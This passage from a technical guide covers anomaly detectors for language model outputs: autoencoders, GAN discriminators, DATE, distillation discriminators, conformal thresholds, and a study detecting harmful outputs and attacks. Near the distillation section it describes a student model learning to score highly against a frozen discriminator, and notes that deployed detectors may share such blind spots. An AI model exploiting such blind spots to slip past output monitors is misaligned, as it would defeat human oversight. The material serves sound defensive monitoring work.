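The second detector is a supervised probe, so it needs labelled examples. Its inputs are the features instead of the raw activations, and it does not use the residual.

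The residual and a classifier on the features can disagree about the same letter. If the sparse autoencoder was trained on a broad collection of internet text, which includes plenty of insults, it rebuilds the insulting refund letter well and the residual is small. But a feature for abusive language may be strongly active, and the classifier would use it. The stray symbols may instead produce a large residual but activate no feature that the classifier has learned to associate with trouble. For the residual to measure distance from refund letters rather than from text in general, the retailer would have to train the sparse autoencoder on its own normal set. Neither method catches the wrong deadline unless the model's activations differ when it gives one.

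Gong and colleagues provide limited evidence on the effect of the sparsity penalty alone. Adding one to an ordinary autoencoder raised its AUROC on surveillance video from 0.917 to 0.929. However, their autoencoder used a compressed code, not the long code that researchers use on language models.

### When the network rebuilds an anomaly

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct data only where it has training examples. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019) concludes that nothing guarantees how the reconstruction error behaves elsewhere. Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this error can be zero arbitrarily far from the normal data.

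Their proof starts with PCA. Let V be the matrix whose k columns are the principal components that the detector keeps. Any code c decodes to a = Vc. Encoding a gives Vᵀa = VᵀVc = c, because the columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Decoding c gives a again, so the error is zero. Nothing limits the size of c, so a can be as far as one likes from every normal example and still have zero error. Bouman and Heskes extend the proof to linear autoencoders, with and without added constants. The repetitive letter at (40, 30) is an example of a distant point with zero error.

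For nonlinear networks, Bouman and Heskes prove the failure only on a simple dataset whose normal points all lie on the diagonal through (1, 1). A ReLU network can rebuild these points by keeping its ReLUs above zero, where they are linear. It then rebuilds (1000, 1000) just as well. They suspect that something similar happens in larger networks. Far enough from the data, no more ReLUs switch on or off, so the network becomes linear there.

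They then looked for the failure in trained networks, starting with two-dimensional data, 100 points per cluster, and a code of one number. A ReLU network trained on a single cluster had lower error in a region well outside the cluster than across much of the cluster itself. With two clusters, a region of low error appeared between them. Sigmoid networks, whose units level off for very large and very small inputs, did not extrapolate beyond a single cluster, but with two clusters they also had a strip of low error in between.

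The next experiment used a larger network trained on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. Bouman and Heskes picked a code outside the region of the training digits, decoded it to an image, and ran that image through the network. The image contained strokes from the three digits but was none of them. Its error was 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for the training images. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, gave an error of 0.022 for a blend of the two digits and at least 1.61 for real digits. These networks cannot simply have been copying their input, because their codes contain only two numbers.

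Bouman and Heskes constructed these images to fall in blind spots, so the images show that blind spots exist but not how often real anomalies fall into them. The blind spots also appeared and disappeared depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and even from one training pass to the next. One low-error region with few training digits contained a slanted 1, which is unusual but normal. Extrapolation can therefore hide an anomaly or prevent a false alarm, and a user who has only normal data cannot tell in advance which it will do.

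Failures on ordinary images suggest that the problem isn't limited to constructed cases. In Yoon and colleagues' test, the plain autoencoder's AUROC was 0.131 when the digit 1 was the anomaly and 0.537 when 9 was. They argue that the network can assemble the missing digit from parts of the others, since a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. A letter that gives headphones a 30-day deadline is also assembled from normal parts, because both the product and the deadline are familiar.

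Autoencoder detectors also do poorly on very simple inputs. When Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and tested it with plain grey images, the AUROC was 0.006, meaning that nearly every grey image had a lower error than nearly every normal photograph. A blank or one-word reply might be the equivalent among refund letters, though none of these studies tested text.

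Many embedding models scale every vector to length 1, which rules out a point ten times as far out as the rest, but activations often have no fixed length. Even with fixed-length embeddings, refund letters fill only a small patch of the directions that a 64-number code can represent, and a linear autoencoder gives a score of zero to every vector in the other directions.

### Adding a distance between codes

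Denouden and colleagues keep the autoencoder as it is and add a second measurement. The Mahalanobis distance of a code z from the normal codes is

M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ is the average normal code and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the code's numbers vary and how they vary together. With a single number, M is just the count of standard deviations from the average. The new anomaly score is αM(E(x)) + βs(x). Denouden and colleagues set α and β so that each part has a standard deviation of 1 on normal data.

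Suppose the normal codes in the four-letter example average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The repetitive letter, with a code of 50, is then 90 standard deviations from the average and no longer passes. The letter with the wrong deadline is only 0.16 standard deviations away, so it still passes.

On MNIST, at the code size that worked best for reconstruction error, the combined score improved the AUROC for eight of the ten digits. The largest gain was for 8, from 0.778 to 0.836, and the gain for 3 was similar, from 0.861 to 0.912. For 5, the combined score lowered the AUROC sharply, from 0.920 to 0.802. The distance also made longer codes usable. With 2 as the normal digit and a code of 64 numbers, it raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.937.

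This repair needs only an average and a covariance matrix, with no new training. However, it treats the normal codes as a single cluster. If letters about clothing and electronics form two separate groups, the average lies between them, and an odd letter whose code falls there may look more typical than a real one. Bouman and Heskes' blend of 0 and 1 came from such a gap. Denouden and colleagues tested only on MNIST, not on text.

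### Penalising low error elsewhere

The *normalized autoencoder* of Yoon and colleagues changes the training so that low error away from the data becomes a fault to correct. It treats the reconstruction error as a measure of probability, with density

p(x) = exp(−s(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant, and Ω is the total of exp(−s(x)/T) over all possible inputs. Dividing by Ω makes the probabilities add up to 1. An input with a low error gets a high probability. In the four-letter example, the error is zero along an infinite line, so Ω would be infinite and no valid density would exist. A normalized autoencoder has to raise the error somewhere along that line.

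During training, a random search finds inputs that the current network rebuilds well. Each step then lowers the error on real training data and raises it on those inputs. If the search reaches a blind spot, training removes it. When the inputs found look just like the training data, the two adjustments cancel out.

This gave the largest improvement over a plain autoencoder in these studies. The average AUROC over the ten MNIST tests rose from 0.677 to 0.955, and with the digit 1 as the anomaly it rose from 0.131 to 0.919. For the grey images against CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.006 to 0.963.

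The search adds computation to training, and the results depend heavily on its design. With two standard ways of starting the search, the MNIST average was only about 0.68, no better than the plain autoencoder. Yoon and colleagues got their better result by starting from images that the decoder produces. They also had to train the network as an ordinary autoencoder first, and they tuned its settings on a separate set of anomalous images, which a strict one-class detector would not have. They tested only on images and artificial two-dimensional data.

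### Rebuilding from stored examples

Gong and colleagues' memory module stops the decoder from receiving an unfamiliar code. During training, the network learns a fixed number of typical codes, 100 for MNIST and 2,000 for video. The module compares each input's code with these stored codes and weights them by similarity. It sets small weights to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and passes the weighted average of the stored codes to the decoder. A network trained on the digit 5 and shown a 9 therefore outputs a 5, and the error is large.

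In the four-letter example, suppose the stored codes run from 4 to 6. No weighted average of them exceeds 6, so the network can at best rebuild the repetitive letter as (4.8, 3.6), which gives the letter a score of at least 44² = 1,936. The letter with the wrong deadline has a code within the stored range, so the memory does not help detect it.

The measured gains are modest. AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST, from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10, and by about 0.015 to 0.024 on three sets of surveillance video. Gong and colleagues also found an improvement on network traffic records. Theirs is the only one of the four repairs tested beyond images and artificial data, but they did not test it on text.

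They report a negligible 0.4 milliseconds of extra computing time per video frame. The main drawback is that the network gets worse at rebuilding normal inputs that differ from the stored examples. *Improving unsupervised anomaly localization by applying multi-scale memories to autoencoders* (2020) argues that combining a fixed set of codes greatly limits what the model can represent, and Bouman and Heskes add that it makes the network harder to train. The retailer would probably get more false alarms on rare but correct letters.

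### Compressing harder

In *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou (2022) argues that reconstruction error is a valid measure only if the input's code falls among the normal codes. The code space should therefore be small enough that normal data fill nearly all of it. But a very short code cannot hold all the details of an image, so Zhou reconstructs an image classifier's activations instead of the pixels, because the activations have already lost most of the irrelevant detail.

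At first this made detection worse. With CIFAR-100 photographs as normal and cropped images from another collection as anomalies, the AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.367. The classifier produced smaller activations for unfamiliar images, and a short vector tends to have a small error just because it is short. Zhou fixed this by dividing the error by the length of the original vector, ‖x − D(E(x))‖ / ‖x‖, which raised the AUROC to 0.986.

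The full method compresses the activations to a list of class probabilities. For a normal image, nearly all the probability should be on one class, so the region of normal codes is small and easy to describe. Separate decoders each undo one step of the compression, and the score combines their errors with the highest class probability. On the same test, this brought the AUROC to 0.994.

The method needs a classifier trained on labelled categories. The retailer might label outputs by type of product or enquiry, but many sets of outputs have no natural categories. The method also works best when the classifier is very confident, so Zhou trained without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. On CIFAR-100 this lowered one classifier's accuracy from 78% to 77% and another's from 77% to 72%. Zhou tested only images, but when scoring a language model's activations, it is worth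 checking whether faulty outputs have shorter vectors. Dividing by length would correct for that, although the repetitive letter would still score zero.

### Searching for blind spots

Bouman and Heskes advise searching a trained autoencoder, whichever version is used, for anomalies that it rebuilds well. If the code has two numbers, the search can try a grid of codes. For longer codes, they suggest using optimisation to adjust a code step by step until its decoded output is far from the normal data but has a low error.

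With refund letters, such a search would produce an embedding that may not match any text. A more practical test is to run many other kinds of real text through the detector, such as news reports, poems, blank replies, complaints in other languages and strings of symbols. If any of these scores lower than a typical refund letter, the detector would miss similar text.

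## Training a discriminator against a generator

Unlike an autoencoder, a discriminator trains on fake letters as well as normal ones, so the anomalies it detects depend largely on the fakes the generator makes.

### The objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced this design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity, V:

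min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E denotes an average, over real data in the first term and over random draws of z in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Suppose the discriminator scores a real refund letter 0.9 and a fake one 0.2. These scores contribute log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33, to V. If the generator then produces a better fake that scores 0.6, the sum falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or −1.02.

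Each round updates the discriminator on a batch of real and fake letters, then updates the generator against the new discriminator. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, warns that training can cycle without settling or suffer mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. After a mode collapse, the retailer's generator might write only about shirts, and the discriminator would see no fake letters about headphones.

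### The best discriminator for a given generator

Now hold the generator fixed. Let p(x) be the density of real data and g(x) the density of the generator's samples. V is then the total, over all possible x, of

p(x) log D(x) + g(x) log(1 − D(x))

If the discriminator can take any value at any x, each x can be treated as a separate problem. The slope of the expression with respect to D is p/D − g/(1 − D). It is zero when p(1 − D) = gD, which gives

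D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

The slope falls steadily as D rises, so this is a maximum. Rearranging gives D*/(1 − D*) = p/g. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, the discriminator thus learns the ratio of two densities without being given either. An anomaly score should depend only on p, but the ratio can be high even where p is tiny. The table shows this with invented densities.

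| Text | p | g | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentence | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Rare anomaly that the generator hardly ever produces | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.91 |
| Equally rare anomaly that the generator often produces | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The anomaly with a D* of 0.91 is 200 times rarer in real data than the normal sentence, yet the discriminator gives it a higher probability of being real. This is because the anomaly is ten times as common in real data as in the generator's output, while the normal sentence is only twice as common. If the retailer flags letters with a low D, it will miss this anomaly. The other anomaly is just as rare in real data but gets a low D because the generator has produced many examples of it. The discriminator therefore measures how common a text is in real data relative to the generator's output, not how rare it is.

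If the generator becomes perfect, g equals p and D* is 0.5 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that V is then −log 4, the lowest value a generator can reach, and that only a perfect generator reaches it. For any other generator, the best discriminator's V is higher by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between g and p, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Against a perfect generator, the best discriminator gives the insult and the routine letter the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

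Some text has essentially no density under either distribution. For example, a string of stray symbols may appear in neither the normal set nor the fakes. The proof in *Generative Adversarial Networks* leaves D undefined at such points, because its value there does not affect V. A trained network still outputs a number for the string, but that number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, much as an autoencoder's error does far from its training data.

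### Real discriminators

These results have led some researchers to give up on the discriminator as a general detector. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) calls it "not a generalized detector of weird things", useful only if the generator can imitate the expected anomalies. *ALGAN* (2022) notes that once the generator is good, the discriminator is separating two nearly identical classes, and the boundary it learns may not be suitable for detecting anomalies. *Anomaly Detection by Leveraging Incomplete Anomalous Knowledge with Anomaly-Aware Bidirectional GANs* (Tian, Su and Yin, 2022) says that discriminator scores generally do worse than reconstruction error for this reason. In Li and colleagues' text benchmarks, the adversarial detector SO-GAAL did no better than guessing, which fits this view.

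*GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues that a trained discriminator can still detect anomalies. The argument that it ends up guessing assumes that the generator matches the full distribution of real data, but the training set is a finite list of examples, while the generator produces a continuous range of samples, including some between and around those examples. The discriminator learns to give low values to samples far from any real example, so it should also give low values to anomalies that resemble those samples. The paper's example is a shirt with asymmetrical sleeves, which a generator of clothing images might produce by accident. The supporting theorem covers Wasserstein GANs, whose discriminators output an unbounded score instead of a probability.

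By this argument, the discriminator has some chance of catching the wrong deadline. A half-trained generator may have learned that refund letters mention 14 or 30 days, but not which deadline goes with which product. It will then produce many letters that give headphones 30 days, and if the normal set contains hardly any, the discriminator learns to reject them. But once the generator learns the rule, it stops producing these examples, and later updates may erase what the discriminator learned from them.

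### Finding the generator's closest sample

The same pair of networks offers a second anomaly score, which uses the generator:

s(x) = min over z of ‖x − G(z)‖²

This is the squared distance from x to the closest sample the generator can produce. A plain GAN has no encoder to supply z, so the detector starts from a random z and adjusts it step by step to reduce the distance. The search takes many passes through the generator for each letter. It can also stop at a poor z, which makes a normal letter look abnormal. Tian and colleagues instead use a bidirectional GAN, which trains an encoder alongside the generator and discriminator so that the encoder can compute z in one pass.

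A generator can also be used to score the four invented letters from the autoencoder example. If it has learned to produce the points zu, with z between 4 and 6, the closest it can get to the garbled text at (1, 4) is (3.2, 2.4), which gives a score of 7.4. As with the memory module, limiting z gives the repetitive letter a very large error but does not help catch the letter with the wrong deadline.

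Unlike the discriminator's output, this score remains useful as the generator improves. A perfect generator can produce every normal letter, and the distance still separates those letters from text it cannot produce. Mode collapse does more harm to this score, because if the generator writes only about shirts, every correct letter about headphones gets a large error.

In *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) studied images that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They report that the discriminator often fails to detect these changes, and that the changes may hardly affect the other anomaly score, the distance to the closest generated image.

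They address this by giving the generator a category as well as z. If an attacker alters a 6 so that the classifier labels it a 7, the detector searches for the closest image among generated 7s, and none of them looks much like a 6. The discriminator also estimates the category, which gives a third score. On images, this method beat the earlier detectors they compared it with, including other GANs. They also tried detecting the attacks from the classifier's internal activations, and activations from layers closer to its output worked less well.

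The retailer could take the product category from the order record. A letter that says "you have 30 days to return your item" is typical of refund letters in general but not of letters about electronics, so a generator restricted to electronics would rarely produce it. The restriction helps because the order record supplies information that the letter does not contain. Wang and colleagues did not try this on text.

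### Sampled words block the gradient

An image generator outputs pixel values, and a small change to one of its weights changes those pixels slightly. Training can therefore work back from the discriminator's output, through the pixels, to calculate how that output changes with each of the generator's weights. These rates of change, together called the gradient, determine which way to adjust each weight.

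A text generator outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then samples one word. A small change to a weight might move the probability of "30" from 0.41 to 0.42, but the sampled word usually stays the same. There is also no word halfway between "14" and "30" for the discriminator to score. The gradient therefore cannot pass back through the sampling step, so it cannot be used to improve the generator.

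The usual way around this is a *policy gradient*, a reinforcement learning technique that treats the discriminator's score as a reward. The generator writes several letters in answer to the same question, and the discriminator scores them. The update then makes letters with above-average scores more likely and below-average ones less likely. If four letters score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so their weights in the update are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The update needs only the slope of each letter's log-probability, which exists because probabilities change smoothly with the generator's parameters. Learning is slow and noisy because each letter gets a single score, which does not show which word lowered it.

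Other methods replace the sampled word with a smooth approximation, such as a weighted average of word vectors, which the generator passes to the discriminator. If the detector takes embeddings as input, the generator can output vectors directly instead of words, but those vectors may not correspond to any real text.

### A text GAN with an autoencoder on top

Ben Fadhel and Nyarko (2019), in *GAN Augmented Text Anomaly Detection with Sequences of Deep Statistics*, built one of the few text anomaly detectors based on a GAN. They trained it with the smooth approximation instead of a policy gradient. Their discriminator sorts text into K known categories plus one for generated text. They chose not to use this extra category to flag anomalies, because generated text does not represent every kind of anomaly and comes to resemble normal text as training goes on.

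The method represents each text by the sequence of outputs from the layers of the adversarially trained discriminator. It then trains an autoencoder on these sequences and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. A text with a high error raises an alarm. Otherwise, the discriminator assigns it to one of the known categories.

They compared 325 newsgroup posts, treated as normal, with 325 film reviews, treated as anomalies. The average error was 0.000125 for the posts and 0.000755 for the reviews. The highest error on any post was 0.000752 and the median error on the reviews was 0.000788, so a threshold between the two would catch more than half of the reviews with no false alarms. However, the lowest error was 0.000011 in both groups, so at least one review looked as normal as any post.

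The result is weak evidence that a GAN discriminator can catch a language model's mistakes. Film reviews differ from newsgroup posts in subject and form, and a simple word count might separate the two. Ben Fadhel and Nyarko say they did not train on the reviews, but they also say they trained the GAN on both datasets. If the discriminator was trained on the reviews, the test was easier than it appears.

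### DATE: spotting replaced words

In *DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021), the generator replaces some words in a normal text instead of writing a whole one, and the discriminator learns to find the replacements. In the paper's example, "bank hikes prices before election" becomes "bank hikes fees before referendum".

The discriminator learns two tasks. In the first, it decides whether each token is original or a replacement. In the second, it identifies which pattern, from a fixed list, specified the positions to replace. Manolache (2021) reports in his master's thesis, *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text*, that training on both tasks is more stable and detects anomalies better than training on either alone.

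After training, DATE discards the generator and runs the discriminator once on each new text, without replacing any tokens. It then averages the tokens' probabilities of being original, and a low average indicates an anomaly. The individual probabilities show which words look out of place, so a clerk could go straight to the suspicious phrase, which isn't possible with the error on an embedding of the whole letter.

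DATE resembles a GAN but is not strictly adversarial. When its generator is a neural network, the generator learns to predict the hidden words correctly, not to fool the discriminator. This avoids the broken gradient, because the generator does not learn from the discriminator's output. Training therefore minimises a weighted sum of the losses of the generator and the two tasks, instead of solving a minimax problem.

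The generator can be a random sampler instead of a network. Manolache also drew replacements uniformly at random from the vocabulary and found that the discriminator then detected anomalies better than it did with the learned generator. He suspects that real anomalies differ greatly from normal text, while a learned generator's replacements are so similar to normal text that they confuse the discriminator.

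The formula for D* supports this explanation. Suppose training replaces half of all tokens with random ones from a vocabulary of 30,000, and ignore the effect of replacements on neighbouring words. If p is now the probability of a word given the rest of the letter, the best estimate that the word is original is

p / (p + 1/30,000)

Because the generator's density is the same for every word, the discriminator's estimate always rises with p, so it ranks words by rarity. It gives 0.003 to a stray symbol with p = 0.0000001 and 0.9999 to a routine word with p = 0.5.

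The same formula suggests that random replacement would do little to help detect the wrong deadline. If "14" has a probability of 0.95 and "30" a probability of 0.001 in a letter about headphones, their estimates are 0.99996 and 0.97. Averaged over a 200-token letter, the difference is about 0.0002, which is too small to notice. If a learned generator instead produces "14" and "30" equally often because it does not capture how the deadline depends on the product, the estimate for "30" falls to 0.002 and the estimate for "14" to 0.66. If that generator improves until it matches the normal letters, both estimates become 0.5.

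Plausible replacements might work better than random ones for detecting subtle errors, provided the generator is somewhat worse than the discriminator at telling correct text from incorrect text. Manolache's comparison does not test this, because his anomalies were posts and news stories from other categories, which random replacement is well suited to detecting.

DATE's AUROC in those tests was 4.7 percentage points above the previous best on 20 Newsgroups and 6.9 points above it on AG News, a collection of news stories. Even when anomalies made up 10% of its training texts, DATE still beat earlier methods trained on normal texts alone. The thesis also applies DATE to authorship, treating one writer's texts as normal and everyone else's as anomalous.

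### Discriminators trained on language model answers

The clearest recent use of adversarial training on language models is in *distillation*, where a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model. Companies often sell access to the text a model generates but not to its probabilities, so the student may have only the teacher's text to learn from.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, make the student the generator. They call the method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score. It reads a prompt with an answer, and for each prompt it trains to score the teacher's answer above the student's by minimising

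−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The student then learns by policy gradient, with the discriminator's score as its reward. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which supplied answers to 200,000 prompts. With a GPT-4o judge as the grader, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 on one set of held-out prompts, compared with 51.7 for the teacher.

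Such a discriminator could flag answers that look like the student's instead of the teacher's. A customer might use one to detect that a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper model. The retailer could apply the method to refund letters by treating its normal set as the teacher's answers and training a small model to imitate them.

In one experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on the answers of a fixed student, froze it, and then used it to train the student further. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were very different from the teacher's but still scored highly. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, this problem did not appear in thousands of steps. An anomaly detector in service is also a frozen discriminator, so it may have similar blind spots. But the student found this one because it was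 rewarded for high scores, and ordinary mistakes might fall into such blind spots much less often.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) examines how a discriminator can forget errors that the generator no longer makes. In its example, a student model can give a correct answer, a hallucinated one or an unhelpful refusal. If an update makes the student switch from hallucinating to refusing, the discriminator no longer receives hallucinated answers in training and may lose its ability to reject them. The retailer's discriminator could likewise lose its ability to reject answers that confuse the deadlines once its generator stopped producing them.

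To fix this, they store 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student answers and draw half of each training batch from this pool. The discriminator then trains on old failures along with new ones, while the student still learns only from its own fresh answers. Students trained this way scored 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points above GAD on average across four sets of prompts, depending on the student and the judge. In one run of 748 updates, the number of times the discriminator did worse than guessing on fresh answers fell from six to one. The pool covers only about 16 training steps, so a failure that disappears for longer would still drop out.

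In the same run, the ordinary GAD discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's 89% of the time on average, so its accuracy was usually far above the 50% that theory predicts for a perfect generator. Training of this length may not bring a language model close enough to its teacher for the discriminator's accuracy to fall to about 50%.

Ma and colleagues also prove that the best score for an answer y to a prompt x is

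log(τ(y|x) / q(y|x)) + c(x)

where τ is the teacher's probability of giving that answer, q is its probability among the negatives (the answers that the discriminator trains to reject), and c(x) is an arbitrary amount that can differ between prompts. This causes a problem for anomaly detection. Normal answers might score around 3 for one prompt and around −2 for another, so a single threshold at 0 would flag every answer to the second prompt. The retailer could correct for this by subtracting the average score of several known good answers to the same question. It could instead train each answer separately as real or fake, as the original GAN does. That removes the arbitrary amount, but in Ye and colleagues' test it produced a slightly worse student, with a score of 47.9 instead of 48.9.

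The formula also gives no penalty to a false statement that the teacher makes as often as the student does, so errors in the normal set are as much a problem here as for an autoencoder.

A discriminator's scores depend on its negative examples, even when the teacher stays the same. Ma and colleagues used the final discriminators from GAD and from their own method to score the same eight answers to each of 128 prompts. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two discriminators mostly gave similar rankings of how closely the answers resembled the teacher's, but the same threshold could still flag different answers depending on which discriminator was used.

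Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, uses discriminators only to measure how similar a student model is to its teacher, and does not train the student against them. Separate classifiers learn to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, before and after the student trains on the teacher's text. Some classifiers receive only the answer, and others also receive the prompt. To check for leakage in the data, the design also includes a classifier that receives only the prompt and should do no better than chance.

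Hasan used 4,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. For a pair of Qwen models, one type of classifier identified the source of 77.8% of answers before distillation and 59.8% after. For a pair of Llama models, another type's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 49.9%, which is chance level. But a different classifier still identified the source of 54.5% of the Llama answers, so two models may behave differently even when one discriminator can't tell them apart. When a third model judged pairs of answers, the remaining differences were clearest in style and formatting, on technical questions, and on prompts with typos or other disturbances.

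A discriminator of this kind could alert the retailer that an update has changed how its model writes, and the same approach can compare a model's answers to two groups of customers. It is less suited to judging individual letters. If it correctly identifies the source of 60% of letters, a few hundred are enough to show that the writing has changed, but its classification of any single letter is close to a guess. All three distillation papers measure how well one model imitates another, and none tests its discriminator as a detector of anomalous answers.

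### When to stop training

The most useful discriminator may come from the middle of training. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes how the generator at first produces near-random samples, so the discriminator learns a loose boundary far from the normal data. As the generated samples improve, the boundary tightens. Eventually the samples match the normal data, the discriminator's output drifts towards 0.5, and detection gets worse. The paper changes the generator's training so that it keeps producing less likely samples, and combines several discriminators to reduce the instability.

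The retailer could save a copy of the discriminator at regular intervals and test each one on 5,000 held-out normal letters and some artificially damaged ones. The damaged letters should include some with random words inserted and some with altered deadlines, since the best copy for detecting one kind may not be the best for the other. The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop, because it reflects how the two networks compare. A copy that recognises its training letters but gives low scores to the held-out normal letters has memorised the training set, and the retailer should reject it even if it catches every damaged letter.

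Balance between the networks also matters. Ye and colleagues got better students when the discriminator was the same size as the student than when it was about twice as large. They also trained both networks on the teacher's answers before adversarial training began. When the discriminator skipped this warm-up, the student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, close to its score before adversarial training. These results measure the student's answers, so they are only indirect evidence about detection.

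### Which negatives to keep

Adding negatives from outside the generator can partly restore the link between a sentence's score and its rarity. *Regularized Cycle Consistent Generative Adversarial Network for Anomaly Detection* (2020) draws extra negatives from a fixed "penalty distribution". If these have density t(x) and are weighted equally with the generator's samples, the best discriminator outputs p / (p + g + t). Suppose the generator is perfect, so that g = p. Without the extra negatives, the normal sentence with p = 0.02 and the rare anomaly with p = 0.0001 would both score 0.5. With them, if t is 0.001 everywhere, the normal sentence scores 0.49 and the anomaly scores 0.08.

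The method beat the detectors it was compared with on four tabular and ten image datasets, and the choice of penalty distribution made little difference. The choice may matter more for text, because random word sequences are almost all gibberish and a discriminator can reject them without learning anything about deadlines.

For the refund letters, a reasonable mix would be letters with random word swaps, fresh fakes from the generator and stored fakes from earlier in training. The swaps cover garbled text, and the stored fakes preserve mistakes that the generator no longer makes. Unlike Ma and colleagues' pool, the store should include samples from all of training, because a detector has to recognise an old mistake whenever it returns. The retailer should also remove any stored fake that is a correct letter, or the discriminator will learn to reject correct ones. Tian and colleagues add real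 anomalies as labelled negatives, but a detector trained on those is no longer one-class.

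## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

A reconstruction error of 0.8 means little unless it is compared with the errors of normal outputs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that with most detectors, it is unclear how a score threshold relates to the false alarm rate until the system is in use. By then, staff may already be ignoring the detector because it has raised so many false alarms.

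### The threshold as a quantile

To avoid this, the retailer can choose a false alarm rate, score normal letters that the detector did not train on, and sort the scores. For N held-out scores and a false alarm rate α, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the exact rule. The threshold is the score in position

⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 held-out letters and a rate of 1%, this is 0.99 × 1,001 = 990.99, which rounds up to 991. The 991st smallest score becomes the threshold, and nine held-out letters score above it.

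The rule works because a new normal letter, ranked by score with the 1,000 held-out letters, is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,001, just under 1%. With the 990th score as the threshold, the probability would be 11/1,001, just over 1%.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same idea as a p-value, which is one plus the number of held-out letters that score at least as high as the new one, divided by N + 1. If four of 1,000 held-out letters score at least as high, the p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.5%, and the detector flags the new letter at the 1% level. The method limits only false alarms, so it works with any one-class detector, and even one that misses every failure can meet the 1% target.

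The 1% false alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 1,000 letters the retailer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that someone with an unlucky set may get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. For nine in ten such sets, the true rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.6%. With 5,000 held-out letters, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for the particular set drawn, with a probability the user chooses, though a detector using them sometimes catches fewer anomalies.

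Bad letters with high scores push the threshold too high. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) points out that bad letters can also make the threshold too low if they score lower than the good ones, as the letter with the wrong deadline did in the autoencoder example. If 200 of the 1,000 letters are low-scoring bad ones, the top nine scores all come from the 800 good letters, and the false alarm rate is about 1.25% instead of 1%.

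### When to reset the threshold

The rule assumes that new normal letters come from the same source as the held-out ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets thresholds for a two-armed robot from normal runs only. It warns that changes in the surroundings, operators or hardware break the same-source assumption, and it recommends recalibrating during long deployments.

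For the retailer, three kinds of change call for a reset:

- A new version of the language model may phrase every letter differently. If the detector reads activations, the retailer must retrain it as well, because the same numbers may no longer represent the same things.
- New users, such as business customers, may ask longer questions and get longer answers.
- New topics, such as furniture deliveries, produce correct letters unlike any in the normal set.

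In each case the retailer needs a fresh sample of normal letters, and somebody has to check them for new faults.

The number of alarms can show when a reset is due. If the detector usually raises about 200 alarms a week and suddenly raises 400, either normal letters have changed or the model has started to fail. Staff have to read some of the flagged letters to find out which.

### The ETH Zürich study

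Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich tested one-class detectors on six language models with 1.5 billion to 26 billion parameters. They collected about 206,000 safe examples per model, including answers to maths, coding and general-knowledge questions, harmless text from the safety benchmarks, and correct refusals of attacks. They trained the detectors on the final-token activations of 80% of these examples and used the other 20% as normal examples in the test.

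The anomalies, about 314,000 per model, covered three kinds of harm: responses to requests for harmful content, toxic and hateful language, and attacks generated by eight algorithms.

One of their two methods, LearnedMask-LoRA, scores outputs by the residual of a sparse autoencoder. It relies on the observation that similar outputs activate similar features. On LLaMA3 8B, explaining 90% of the variation in the features took 72 principal components across all safe outputs, but 22 within a typical group of similar outputs when using only the features most often active in that group.

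1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of safe outputs. Its code has 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 are active for a typical output.
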